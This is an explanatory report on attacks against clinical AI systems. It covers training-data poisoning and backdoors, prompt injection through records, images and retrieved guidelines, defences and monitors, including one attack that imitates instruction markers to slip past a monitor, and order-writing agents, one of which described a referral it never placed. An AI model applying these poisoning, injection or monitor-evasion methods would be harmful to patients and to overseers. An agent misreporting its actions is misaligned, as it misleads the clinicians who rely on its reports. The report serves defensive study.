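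Limiting what a system can do with a wrong prediction avoids some of these problems. *GlucOS* aims to keep patients safe even if the prediction model is malicious and can request any dose of insulin. *KnowSafe* (2023) combines medical knowledge with learned models to step in before insulin delivery becomes dangerous. In two simulators, against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked, it kept glucose between 70 and 180 in every run. A simpler safeguard that looked only one step ahead failed in 77% of the hazardous cases. This approach suits insulin because a pump can refuse or reduce a dose. It doesn't help when an attacker suppresses a sepsis alert, because there is no dose to limit and someone still has to notice the illness without the alert.

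## Corrupted training data

A risk model trained on past patients' records that contain false lactate results can later make wrong predictions for patients whose own data is correct. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of data poisoning many times in laboratories, but nobody seems to have documented a case in a hospital.

### From false records to a wrong dose

A language model, unlike a risk model, learns in stages. In pretraining, its developer trains it to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer or a hospital continues the training with far fewer examples, such as patient notes paired with good answers. Some developers also train it on people's ratings of its answers. An attacker can try to add or alter data at each stage.

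Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, describe poisoning as two nested problems. The attacker chooses the false examples P that

maximise W(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

Here D is the genuine data and, as before, θ is the model's parameters and L is its error. W measures how well the trained model achieves the attacker's goal. The developer solves the inner problem by training the model as usual, because training gives false examples the same weight as genuine ones.

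A hypothetical model recommends a weekly dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, by averaging the doses that suited similar past patients. Of its 1,000 past patients, ten had a gene variant and needed only 10 mg a week. Someone adds two false records of patients with the variant who took 40 mg. The average for the variant rises from 10 mg to 15 mg, so the next such patient gets 50% too much and might bleed. Because the other 99% of patients get the same doses as before, a test across all patients would show the model's average error rising by only about 0.05 mg, probably too little to prompt an investigation.

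### General errors, false beliefs and backdoors

The simplest kind of poisoning makes a model worse for almost everyone. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on models that predict warfarin doses from patients' characteristics, genes and other drugs. With 8% false records in the training data, the predicted dose changed by 75% for half of the patients. Developers should catch damage this large in ordinary testing if the test records are clean. But they usually set aside part of the same data for testing, so false records can end up there too.

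A targeted false belief affects only one subject, such as the gene variant in the warfarin example. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) worked with BioGPT, a small medical language model, and notes on breast cancer patients. Their poisoned examples promoted mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, as a painkiller in place of Tylenol. The poisoned model's answers scored close to a clean model's on standard measures of text quality.

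A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. If the trigger occurs in one note in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 notes has about a 90% chance of not containing it. The trigger can also be inconspicuous. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used a pattern of missing values to control a model that predicts death. Real records already have many missing values, so a few more would attract little attention.

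### Changed advice on vaccines, drugs and scans

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, ran one of the broadest tests of data poisoning in medical models. They used 1,200 discharge notes from an American hospital's critical care units, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The models advised on COVID-19 vaccination, prescribed drugs and chose diagnostic tests. The poisoned answers discouraged vaccination, ordered unnecessary scans and combined ibuprofen with warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding.

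In a separate attack, the researchers left the model unchanged and added a malicious instruction that the user couldn't see. This requires control of the software around the model. For each of two models, the table gives the share of test patients who received each recommendation.

| Model | Vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unaltered | 88% | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on clean answers | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
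| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on poisoned answers | 20% | 60% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, hidden instruction | 6% | 61% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unaltered | 99.5% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on clean answers | 100% | 5% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on poisoned answers | 13% | 95% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, hidden instruction | 2.5% | 86% | 95.5% |

Fine-tuning on poisoned data shifted the other six models in the same direction. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, but the newer ones were no more resistant than the older ones.

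The attack needed a large share of poisoned data. Yang and colleagues varied that share from 0 to 100% of the fine-tuning data, and harmful recommendations rose with it. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only at around 75%. Someone who slipped a few bad answers into a hospital's training set would therefore achieve little. The researchers were considering an attacker who fine-tunes a model with as much poisoned data as they like and then distributes it to others.

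To test whether poisoning reduced general medical ability, the researchers gave three standard sets of medical questions to versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned entirely on poisoned answers. The scores ranged from 6.5 percentage points lower to 2.7 points higher than those of versions fine-tuned on clean answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that performance hardly suffered, but this slightly understates the decline. The largest fall, from 67.7% to 61.2% for the model trained on poisoned drug advice, is about three times its standard error. However, a hospital would have no clean version to compare with, and one of the clean versions in the study scored only 61.6% on the same questions.

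The benchmarks missed the damage because most of their questions were about other topics. A direct test would have found it quickly, since this poison had no trigger. If a model recommends a dangerous drug pair for 60% of patients, there is a 99% chance that it will do so for at least one of five test patients.

### Medical falsehoods in pretraining data

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues attacked the pretraining stage by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The dataset was The Pile, according to TechSpot, and the falsehoods covered 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on the chosen topics. Models trained on the altered data repeated the falsehoods and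 gave more harmful answers on unrelated medical subjects.

When the researchers reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. TechSpot doesn't give the rate for a clean model, so it is unclear how many of these errors the poisoning caused. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant. The poisoned models matched clean ones on five medical benchmarks, and further instruction training did not fix them.

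For a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, 0.001% of the training data is 20 million tokens. The researchers estimated that this would take 40,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which would cost less than $100 to generate. Getting all 40,000 into a developer's dataset would be much harder, because developers filter what they collect.

As a defence, Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Software picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks whether the graph supports the stated connection. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone. The check works with any model and runs on ordinary computers. However, it can miss advice that is true in general but wrong for a particular patient. Ibuprofen relieves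 pain, so recommending it to someone on warfarin would pass the check if the graph listed only treatments.

### How many false examples are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that at least one kind of backdoor takes about the same number of poisoned documents to plant in large models as in small ones, even though larger models learn from more text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

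The trigger made these models write gibberish, which is easy to measure but unlikely to harm a patient unnoticed. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, planted a backdoor in two small models fine-tuned for psychological counselling. In their scenario, two accomplices pose as patient and counsellor and contribute their conversations to the training data. With 500 planted conversations, under 0.6% of all exchanges, the models named a specific antidepressant in 82% to 92% of tests that contained the trigger. With 100, they did so in 8% to 19%. The trigger was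 an ordinary expression of distress, so a real patient could set off the backdoor without any further action by the attacker. Without the trigger, the models almost never named such a drug, and their counselling was about as good as before.

The attacks required very different amounts of poisoned data, from a few hundred examples to 40,000 articles or most of a fine-tuning set, most likely because some poisoned examples had to compete with true ones. Clean data contains little about what should follow a rare trigger, so a few hundred examples can determine the model's response. A falsehood about a common drug has to compete with many true statements, and in the test by Yang and colleagues, the poisoned answers directly contradicted clean answers to the same kind of question.

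Abtahi and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, typically with success rates of at least 60%. They reviewed 41 studies and ran no attacks themselves. The experiments behind the range mostly used general text and standard photographs, with some medical images. The range is reasonable for backdoors but too low for the falsehoods that Yang and colleagues tested, which need no trigger. It is also uncertain for today's largest models, because the studies tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters.

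### Hospitals that train together

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends the changed parameters to a central server. The server averages them and returns the result to the hospitals.

Abtahi and colleagues imagine 50 hospitals training a shared model, one of which has 250 false samples among its 20,000. Those samples make up 1.25% of that hospital's data and 0.025% of the total. All 50 hospitals would receive the backdoor, and none could inspect the others' records to find its source. The server can discount updates that differ sharply from the rest, but a careful attacker can keep an update within the normal range. This is one of eight scenarios in the paper, none of which describes a real incident. The closest measurement they list comes from a simulation with one malicious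 participant, in which attacks using 250 samples succeeded at least 60% of the time.

The organisation that runs the server could also be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a backdoor planted from the server in a model that answers medical questions. The poisoned examples added an advertisement for a clinic to otherwise normal advice. Discounting unusual updates does not prevent this attack, because the attacker averages the updates.

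### How realistic the access routes are

Anyone can publish on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. That is 270 times the smallest share that Alber and colleagues found harmful. But the attacker can't choose which hospital uses the model, and later training may weaken the effect. This method is therefore better suited to promoting a product widely than to hurting a particular patient.

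Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but an attacker needs fewer false examples to corrupt it. The counselling attack needs an accomplice who qualifies as an expert, whereas hospital staff already have access. Abtahi and colleagues consider an insider who adds 100 to 200 biased ratings to the 1,000 to 5,000 examples that a hospital uses to adapt a language model. Ratings are a more plausible target than patients' records, because hundreds of false records could affect current patients and expose the insider long before the model learned from them.

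The easiest route may be to offer hospitals a free model that is already corrupt. The attacker then needs no access to anyone's data and can edit the model directly instead of training it. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's parameters was enough to insert false biomedical facts, while its performance on other medical tasks held up. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false facts. For language models already in use, though, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that misleading text planted in their input is often a more pressing threat than poisoned training data.

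### Finding and removing the poison

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from, who entered it and who changed it. A developer can use it to remove everything from a suspect source and retrain the model. But it can't show that an example is true. Data from the two accomplices in the counselling attack, for instance, would have had good provenance.

Developers can also filter the data. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly fit a model and set aside the records that fit it worst, which kept the error within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. A later study, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), used a similar filter on warfarin data in which 2% of the records were false, and found that fewer patients got unacceptable doses. A filter may also discard the records of genuine patients with unusual needs, such as the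 ten with the gene variant. Text is harder to filter. The filters that Xia and colleagues tried left nearly all the planted conversations in the data.

Yang and colleagues reworded each question before giving it to a poisoned model, which lowered the attack success rate by an average of 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama 3.3. When the attacker had also trained on reworded questions, the reduction shrank to 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama 3.3.

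A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can write its own test cases for high-risk drugs such as warfarin, insulin, opioids and digoxin, and keep them out of all training data. A few dozen cases per drug would catch most learned errors common enough to affect many patients, but would probably miss a backdoor.

Comparing the outputs of independently trained models could catch a backdoor, because the comparison uses real patients' data and doesn't require anyone to know the trigger. If one model suddenly recommends an antidepressant and two others don't, a clinician can review the case. Abtahi and colleagues propose this, along with comparing a model with its own earlier versions, but they say nobody has validated their design or measured how many false alarms it would cause. The models also have to be independent, because two products built on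 the same pretrained model could share a backdoor and make the same wrong recommendation.

A hospital that finds a poisoned model can return to an earlier version if it has kept one, but it is difficult to know how far back to go. If poisoning takes six to twelve months to detect, as Abtahi and colleagues estimate, a hospital that retrains every three months may have to discard its last two to four versions. The false records would also still be in the EHR, so retraining would bring the fault back unless someone had traced and removed them.

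## Misleading text planted in what language models read

An attacker who can't reach a language model's training data may still be able to plant text in something the model reads, which is called prompt injection. Unlike poisoned fine-tuning, it leaves the model unchanged, so going back to an earlier version doesn't help. Suppose the woman with pneumonia brings a letter from another hospital, and someone has added a sentence that makes the model leave digoxin out of its summary. A doctor who reads only the summary might then prescribe clarithromycin. Researchers have often made such attacks work in tests, but nobody seems to have documented one on a real patient.

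### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

In ordinary software, a note is only data. If a doctor types "delete this record" into a note, the EHR stores the words and does nothing else. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one piece of text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the arrangement as

F(p ∥ d)

Here p is the developer's prompt, such as a request to summarise a record, d is the record, and ∥ joins the two end to end. The model, F, produces its answer from the combined text. If d contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may follow it, because nothing in the combined text reliably shows who wrote each sentence.

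Developers try to restore the boundary by putting markers around the data, labelling it as untrusted or warning the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these practices as useful but not as a hard security boundary. A model learns to respect such labels from examples, and it can fail to respect them when the text is unlike those examples.

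*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no defence can be perfect for models built this way. The proof combines three results:

- the model represents instructions and data in the same form, so it can't reliably recover where a word came from;
- words from untrusted sources enter the same calculations that determine what the model does;
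- training covers a finite number of examples, but an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

The proof applies to models without an enforced separation, so a different design might avoid the problem. It also rules out only perfect prevention, and a defence that stopped 99% of attacks would still be useful.

However, separating instructions from data would not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can mislead even a system that ignores every outside instruction. If the letter falsely states that the woman stopped taking digoxin last month, the model could leave the drug out without following any instruction.

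### How outside text reaches a clinical model

Some products take in patients' messages or images, as well as notes, letters and reference material like those the Brussels system reads. Different people could plant text in each source.

| Route | Who could plant text | Why staff might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied notes | Anyone who can write in the record | Colleagues copy the text into later notes under new names and dates |
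| Patient messages | The patient, or someone with the patient's login | Staff may read only the model's summary or draft reply |
| Scanned documents | Anyone who handled the document before it arrived | Software turns the page into text that nobody rereads |
| Images | Anyone who can alter the file | The text can be too small or faint to see |
| Retrieved guidelines | Anyone who can edit or publish a source that the software searches | The doctor sees the answer but rarely the whole document |

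Copying helps an attacker because a planted sentence can outlast the document it came in. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) point out in *The Model Knows Better* that progress notes draw on earlier notes and on other systems. A false recommendation copied this way may eventually seem to come from several clinicians.

Planted text can affect the most patients when it is in a retrieved guideline. Many products search a library for passages relevant to the doctor's question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A sentence planted in a pneumonia guideline could affect every patient whose doctor asks about pneumonia, whereas one in the woman's letter affects only her care.

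The main medical tests have used notes, images, retrieved documents and altered questions. Patient messages and scanned documents are also plausible routes for misleading text, but there is less evidence for them.

### Commands and false evidence

Some planted text contains commands, such as to ignore earlier instructions or leave out a diagnosis. Other text misleads the model with an invented study, a false guideline or a specialist's supposed opinion. This second kind need not contain any commands, and it can look like the recommendations in ordinary medical notes.

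Models often accept misleading text. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researcher Eyal Klang says that models can repeat a made-up recommendation in a discharge note as if it were standard care, because the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models elaborated on invented clinical details in 50% to 82% of cases.

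Persuasive text can influence a model even when its source is obvious. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, without concealing anything from the models or telling them to choose the drug.

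### Simulated conversations with patients

The most widely reported attack success rate comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), published in *JAMA Network Open*. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a complaint and asks a model for treatment. They ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without an attack, for a total of 216 dialogues.

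The attack added text to the patient's message when the patient asked for treatment. For products supported by some real evidence, such as red ginseng or opioids, the added text fitted the patient's situation and made the product seem reasonable. For the most dangerous recommendations, the text cited invented studies or guidelines. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model's next answer recommended the unsafe treatment, and they checked again two turns later.

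| Unsafe recommendation | Successful attacks | Still present two turns later |
|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng, for conditions including diabetes, cancer and bleeding | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Meperidine, an opioid, for a patient on an antidepressant that makes it dangerous | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Oxycodone, an opioid, for cough, headache or dental pain | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
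| All | 102 of 108 | 75 of 108 |

All 36 attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded, as did all 36 on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Six of the 36 attacks on Claude 3 Haiku failed, including all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide. Without an attack, the three models gave unsafe recommendations in at most four of 108 dialogues. The later opioid results are less clear, because 10 of the 36 opioid dialogues without an attack also contained mildly inappropriate advice by then.

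The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time. This attack simulated malicious code in the user's browser that changed the first message before it reached the model. It succeeded in all five attempts against GPT-5, all five against Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results are good evidence that the models often failed to reject false medical evidence placed directly in their input, but they are weaker evidence about hospital products. A hospital system usually adds its own instructions and filters, takes much of its text from the patient record, and shows its answer to a clinician. The study tested none of these features. Its 108 attacks also came from only 12 scenarios, so they are less varied than attacks from 108 separate scenarios would be.

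The browser attack is also an odd choice, because anyone who can rewrite a patient's message in the browser can probably rewrite the model's displayed answer too. That would work even if the model resisted prompt injection. Prompt injection is more useful to someone who can add a document to the record but can't change the software.

### Obeying the attacker and harming the patient

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted, whether that output is harmless or deadly. A model can produce the output an attacker wanted without endangering anyone, for instance by citing a false source in otherwise sound advice. It can also give dangerous advice that only partly matches what the attacker wanted.

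In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built a set of test cases that measures harm instead. Of its 9,697 cases, 1,226 are attacks. The rest are ordinary or borderline medical questions, which show whether a defence makes a model refuse too often. The planted text is in the user's question in 644 attacks and in a retrieved document in the other 582. Another language model scores the harm in each answer from 0 to 4.

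The study reports the share of answers that scored at least 2 (moderate harm), which it calls an attack success rate, and the share that scored at least 3 (severe harm). Both figures measure harm, so they don't directly show how often a model followed an attacker's instructions without causing harm. The table gives results for five of the 13 models, without any added defence.

| Model | Question: moderate or worse | Question: severe | Document: moderate or worse | Document: severe |
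|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Misleading text caused severe harm far more often when it was planted in the question than when it was planted in a document. Attacks through documents still caused at least moderate harm in more than half of the cases, but for several models most of these answers did not cause severe harm. MedGemma and Meditron were not immune despite their extra medical training.

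Placement may not explain the whole difference, because the attacks on questions were built from medical exam cases, while the attacks through documents were built from questions about research papers. Lee, Jang and Choi also assumed that the software had already retrieved the poisoned document, which an attacker would first have to arrange.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Each model faced only 67 attacks through questions and 64 through documents in the final test, so a rate of 1.6% is one answer out of 64. The model that scored the harm also gave an unusable verdict about 27% of the time. The researchers counted those answers as unsafe, which is cautious for a safety test but raises the rates. Two clinicians who also scored 300 answers agreed on whether the harm was severe in 97% of cases, so people seem able to recognise at least severe harm consistently.

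### Teams of models that discuss a case

If one model can be misled, a second opinion might help. Some research systems give several copies of a model different clinical roles and have them discuss a case before answering. Sakib and colleagues tested two such systems. MDAgents assigns a case to one model or a team, depending on how complex the case is, while MedAgents has several models in specialist roles discuss it until they agree.

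Sakib and colleagues used 591 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and added one passage to the end of each patient's record. The passage promoted a wrong answer chosen at random. Two of the eight kinds of attack used commands, and six used persuasion. The researchers counted how often the system switched from a correct answer to the attacker's answer.

With Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded less often against the multi-agent teams MDAgents (26.8% of cases) and MedAgents (21.7%) than against a single model (28.7%). With Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against a single model (52.2%).

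Discussion corrects errors when members make different ones, because the majority can outvote a member who is wrong, but here every member read the same planted passage. The attack raised the share of cases in which most members of an MDAgents team with Llama agreed on a wrong answer from about one in five to almost two thirds. Under attack, the wrong answer they agreed on was nearly always the attacker's. In one example, a false note about expert consensus changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medicine to reassurance.

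A team might do better if its members read different documents, or if one member saw only test results and not the notes. Sakib and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

### Filters, warnings and reminders

Sakib and colleagues also compared seven existing defences. The table gives the attack success rate for four of them and for the researchers' own method, which checks clinical judgments.

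| Defence | Qwen, single | Qwen, MDAgents | Qwen, MedAgents | Llama, single | Llama, MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.8% | 21.7% | 52.2% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 20.1% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Markers around the data | 30.3% | 27.8% | 18.4% | 53.6% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 36.3% |
| PromptArmor | 14.3% | 15.0% | 9.9% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
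| Judgment check | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

PromptGuard 2, a small model trained to recognise planted text, stopped every attack that gave a command but none of the six kinds that used persuasion instead. The average share of attacks it stops therefore depends entirely on the mix of attacks, and an attacker who knew about the filter would avoid commands. In this test, the tool gave no answer for any record the filter flagged, so an attacker could also disable the tool for a chosen patient by planting text that the filter would flag.

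PromptArmor uses a language model to find planted text, then removes it. It did better on MedQA, but it flagged none of the planted text in MPIB or in MedMisBench, another medical test set. It is designed to look for instructions, and the planted text in those two sets reads like medical advice.

Training a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads reduced accuracy more than it reduced successful attacks. With Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, the attack success rate against MDAgents fell from 60.9% to 54.7%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9%.

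A reminder to be careful is easy to add, and the largest study of such a reminder comes from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models openly unsafe requests, such as to skip follow-up blood tests to save work. Each model chose between safe and unsafe actions, with or without a short reminder to verify or escalate anything that conflicted with patient safety. The reminder reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%.

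That average combines two very different sets of cases. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that 501 of the 601 cases were synthetic and the other 100 came from a database of real hospital records.

| Cases | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Based on real discharge advice | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |

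In the cases based on real records, which are closer to hospital work, the models still made a harmful choice about a quarter of the time even with the reminder. Omar and colleagues suggest that an unsafe request is harder to recognise when it is written in routine clinical wording.

They also varied the pressure on the models, for example by having a superior give the order or by promising that someone else would take responsibility. The models made harmful choices most often when a superior gave the order, but the rate was only 16.0%, compared with 14.3% under no pressure, so their readiness to carry out a plain request explains far more of the harm than deference to rank.

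The reminder improved 19 of the 20 models, according to Nordqvist, but their answers were not fully consistent. When the researchers repeated the same case ten times, the type of answer changed at least once in about a fifth of these sets of ten. A hospital that tests a case only once could therefore see a safe answer and later get an unsafe one.

Omar and colleagues tested unsafe requests, which are easier to defend against than planted text. A model can detect that skipping a blood test is risky, but false evidence is designed to make the risky choice look safe. The warning that Sakib and colleagues tested helped Qwen but did almost nothing for Llama. In MPIB, stricter instructions even raised severe harm from attacks placed in the question from 76.1% to 86.6% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A reminder is worth including, but a hospital should test it on the model it uses.

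### Checking judgments against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues noticed that models often followed planted text that they could recognise as wrong. When the researchers asked the same model to judge the text separately, against the patient's symptoms and test results, it rejected the text in 84% to 89% of the cases in which it had just followed it. They built a defence around this second look:

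1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model checks whether any judgment supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks every judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It ignores who supposedly made the judgment, so a false claim of expert consensus carries no extra weight.
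4. The software removes the judgments that fail, and the original system answers again.

Clinicians' notes similarly keep the patient's symptoms and results apart from the assessment and plan. The separation matters because planted text could otherwise be used as evidence for its own claims. When the researchers skipped the labelling step, the false expert consensus succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

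The full defence lowered the attack success rate on MedQA to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and accuracy without an attack changed by less than half a percentage point. It also worked with MedGemma, where the success rate of attacks on MDAgents fell from 53.7% to 6.0%. The defence was less effective on MPIB, where the share of harmful answers from MDAgents fell from 26.5% to 14.1% with Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama.

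Sakib and colleagues then tested the defence against attackers who knew how it worked. For example, one attack presented a recommendation as a finding, and another claimed that someone had already verified the recommendation. These attacks succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% without the defence. Attackers who saw each answer and could rewrite their text up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. A patient using a chatbot might get this kind of feedback, but someone who plants a sentence in a guideline usually would not.

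The defence also removes good advice that the checking model can't confirm. On the hardest questions, adding a true note that supported the right answer raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence on. Doctors ask specialists for help with such hard cases. A hospital could reduce the loss by showing the removed sentences to the doctor, or by giving the checking model trusted references, as Sakib and colleagues suggest.

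The defence does not cover false findings. If a planted note gives the man with the blood clot a false creatinine of 1.0, the check treats that number as evidence and may approve a dangerous dose of enoxaparin. It would also accept a false statement that the woman has stopped taking digoxin. Only a comparison with the laboratory system or the pharmacy's records could reveal these false entries.

The method costs about $2 per 1,000 exam questions. Hospital records are much longer, and the small model has to label every sentence, so using it in a hospital would cost more. Nobody has shown that the labels would stay accurate across years of notes by many authors.

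### Text hidden in images and missing diagnoses

All these defences are designed to stop an attacker from changing an answer, but an attacker can also make a model leave something out. An omission, like a suppressed alert, gives the clinician nothing to question. Hauke and colleagues tested this with 50 de-identified discharge letters from real patients and 19 medical images, including CT scans and photographs of skin. They planted instructions in the letters, or in faint type below the images, telling the model to write a reassuring summary without diagnoses. For one patient, the normal summary named a kidney cancer, while the one produced under attack was fluent and cheerful and didn't mention it.

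Two physicians then read a sample of the answers without seeing the letters or images. They flagged almost none of the answers with missing diagnoses, but flagged 74% to 87% of those where text in an image had made the model recommend a particular blood pressure drug.

Hauke and colleagues also tried to detect the attacks inside the model. One program translated the model's internal activity into words, and another language model looked for signs of manipulation in the translation. For missing diagnoses in letters, this method caught 45 to 49 of 50 attacks, depending on how the researchers planted the text, while reading the answers alone caught one or two. False alarms on clean letters and images were rare.

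The monitor missed most cases of one attack, which imitated the markers around a developer's instructions. This attack made the model recommend the chosen drug in all 50 letters, but the monitor flagged only seven of them. On a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, it flagged the attack no more often than clean letters. The monitor also needs access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet normally doesn't have.

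Planted text does more damage if the model can act on it, as the AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah can. If the model only writes summaries, safeguards outside it still work. The woman's interaction alert checks the EHR's medication list, not the summary, so if her doctor orders clarithromycin, the warning about digoxin will still appear.

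## AI systems that can place or renew orders

An agent with permission to write orders can act on its own mistake. If a planted sentence hid the woman's digoxin from it, the agent could order clarithromycin, and the order would go ahead unless a person or a fixed rule stopped it. Researchers have tested such agents in simulated hospitals, and in Utah an AI system has handled prescription renewals for real patients since January 2026. Nobody seems to have documented an attack that made an agent write a harmful order for a patient.

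### From the record to the pharmacy

Suppose the agent must choose the woman's antibiotic. It requests her results, medication list and notes through FHIR, and the model reads them and picks a drug. The model then produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary software converts the tool call into a FHIR write request to create a new medication order on the server.

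FHIR lets a program label an order as a draft or as active. A draft waits for a clinician to sign it, while an active order can go straight to the pharmacy. A hospital can require a clinician's signature on every order from an AI agent by accepting only drafts from agents.

| Step | What the agent or hospital does | What can stop a wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent fetches results, drugs and notes | Little, because the server can limit what the agent reads but can't tell whether it is true |
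| Deciding | The model picks a drug and dose | A second model that checks the choice |
| Writing | The agent sends the order to the FHIR server | The server, if the agent's token doesn't allow writing; a fixed rule on drugs and doses |
| Approval | The order waits as a draft | A clinician who rejects or corrects it |
| Dispensing | The pharmacy prepares the drug | The interaction alert; a pharmacist |

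Fixed rules have a major advantage over the model because an attacker's text cannot change how they work. A rule that blocks all opioid orders from agents will still block them when an attacker fully controls the model's output. But a rule catches only the problems its designers anticipated. A dose limit, for example, would allow an ordinary dose of clarithromycin even if the patient takes another drug that interacts dangerously with it.

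### What the agents in PhysicianBench could do

In PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues gave each agent 14 tools, of which nine searched the record, four created new entries and one saved files. To order a drug, the agent supplied little more than the patient, the drug's name, the dose and the frequency. The server stored the order immediately, without a clinician's approval. None of the tools could edit or delete an existing entry, so an agent could add a dangerous drug but could not remove digoxin from the medication list to silence an alert. Hospitals that give agents write access could easily copy this restriction.

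The 100 tasks came from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and took an average of 27 tool calls each. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 41% of the prescribing tasks. It would complete only an estimated 28% of the tasks three times in a row. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

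Nobody attacked the agents in this test, but tampering could be mistaken for the kinds of ordinary errors they made. When an agent failed to carry out an action, it had often described the right order in its note but never placed it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 mistook the type of a patient's adrenal disease and recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that could have raised her blood pressure and lowered her potassium. Its plan also included an urgent cardiology referral that it never ordered. A doctor who read only the plan would have assumed the referral had been ordered.

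### Utah's renewal pilot

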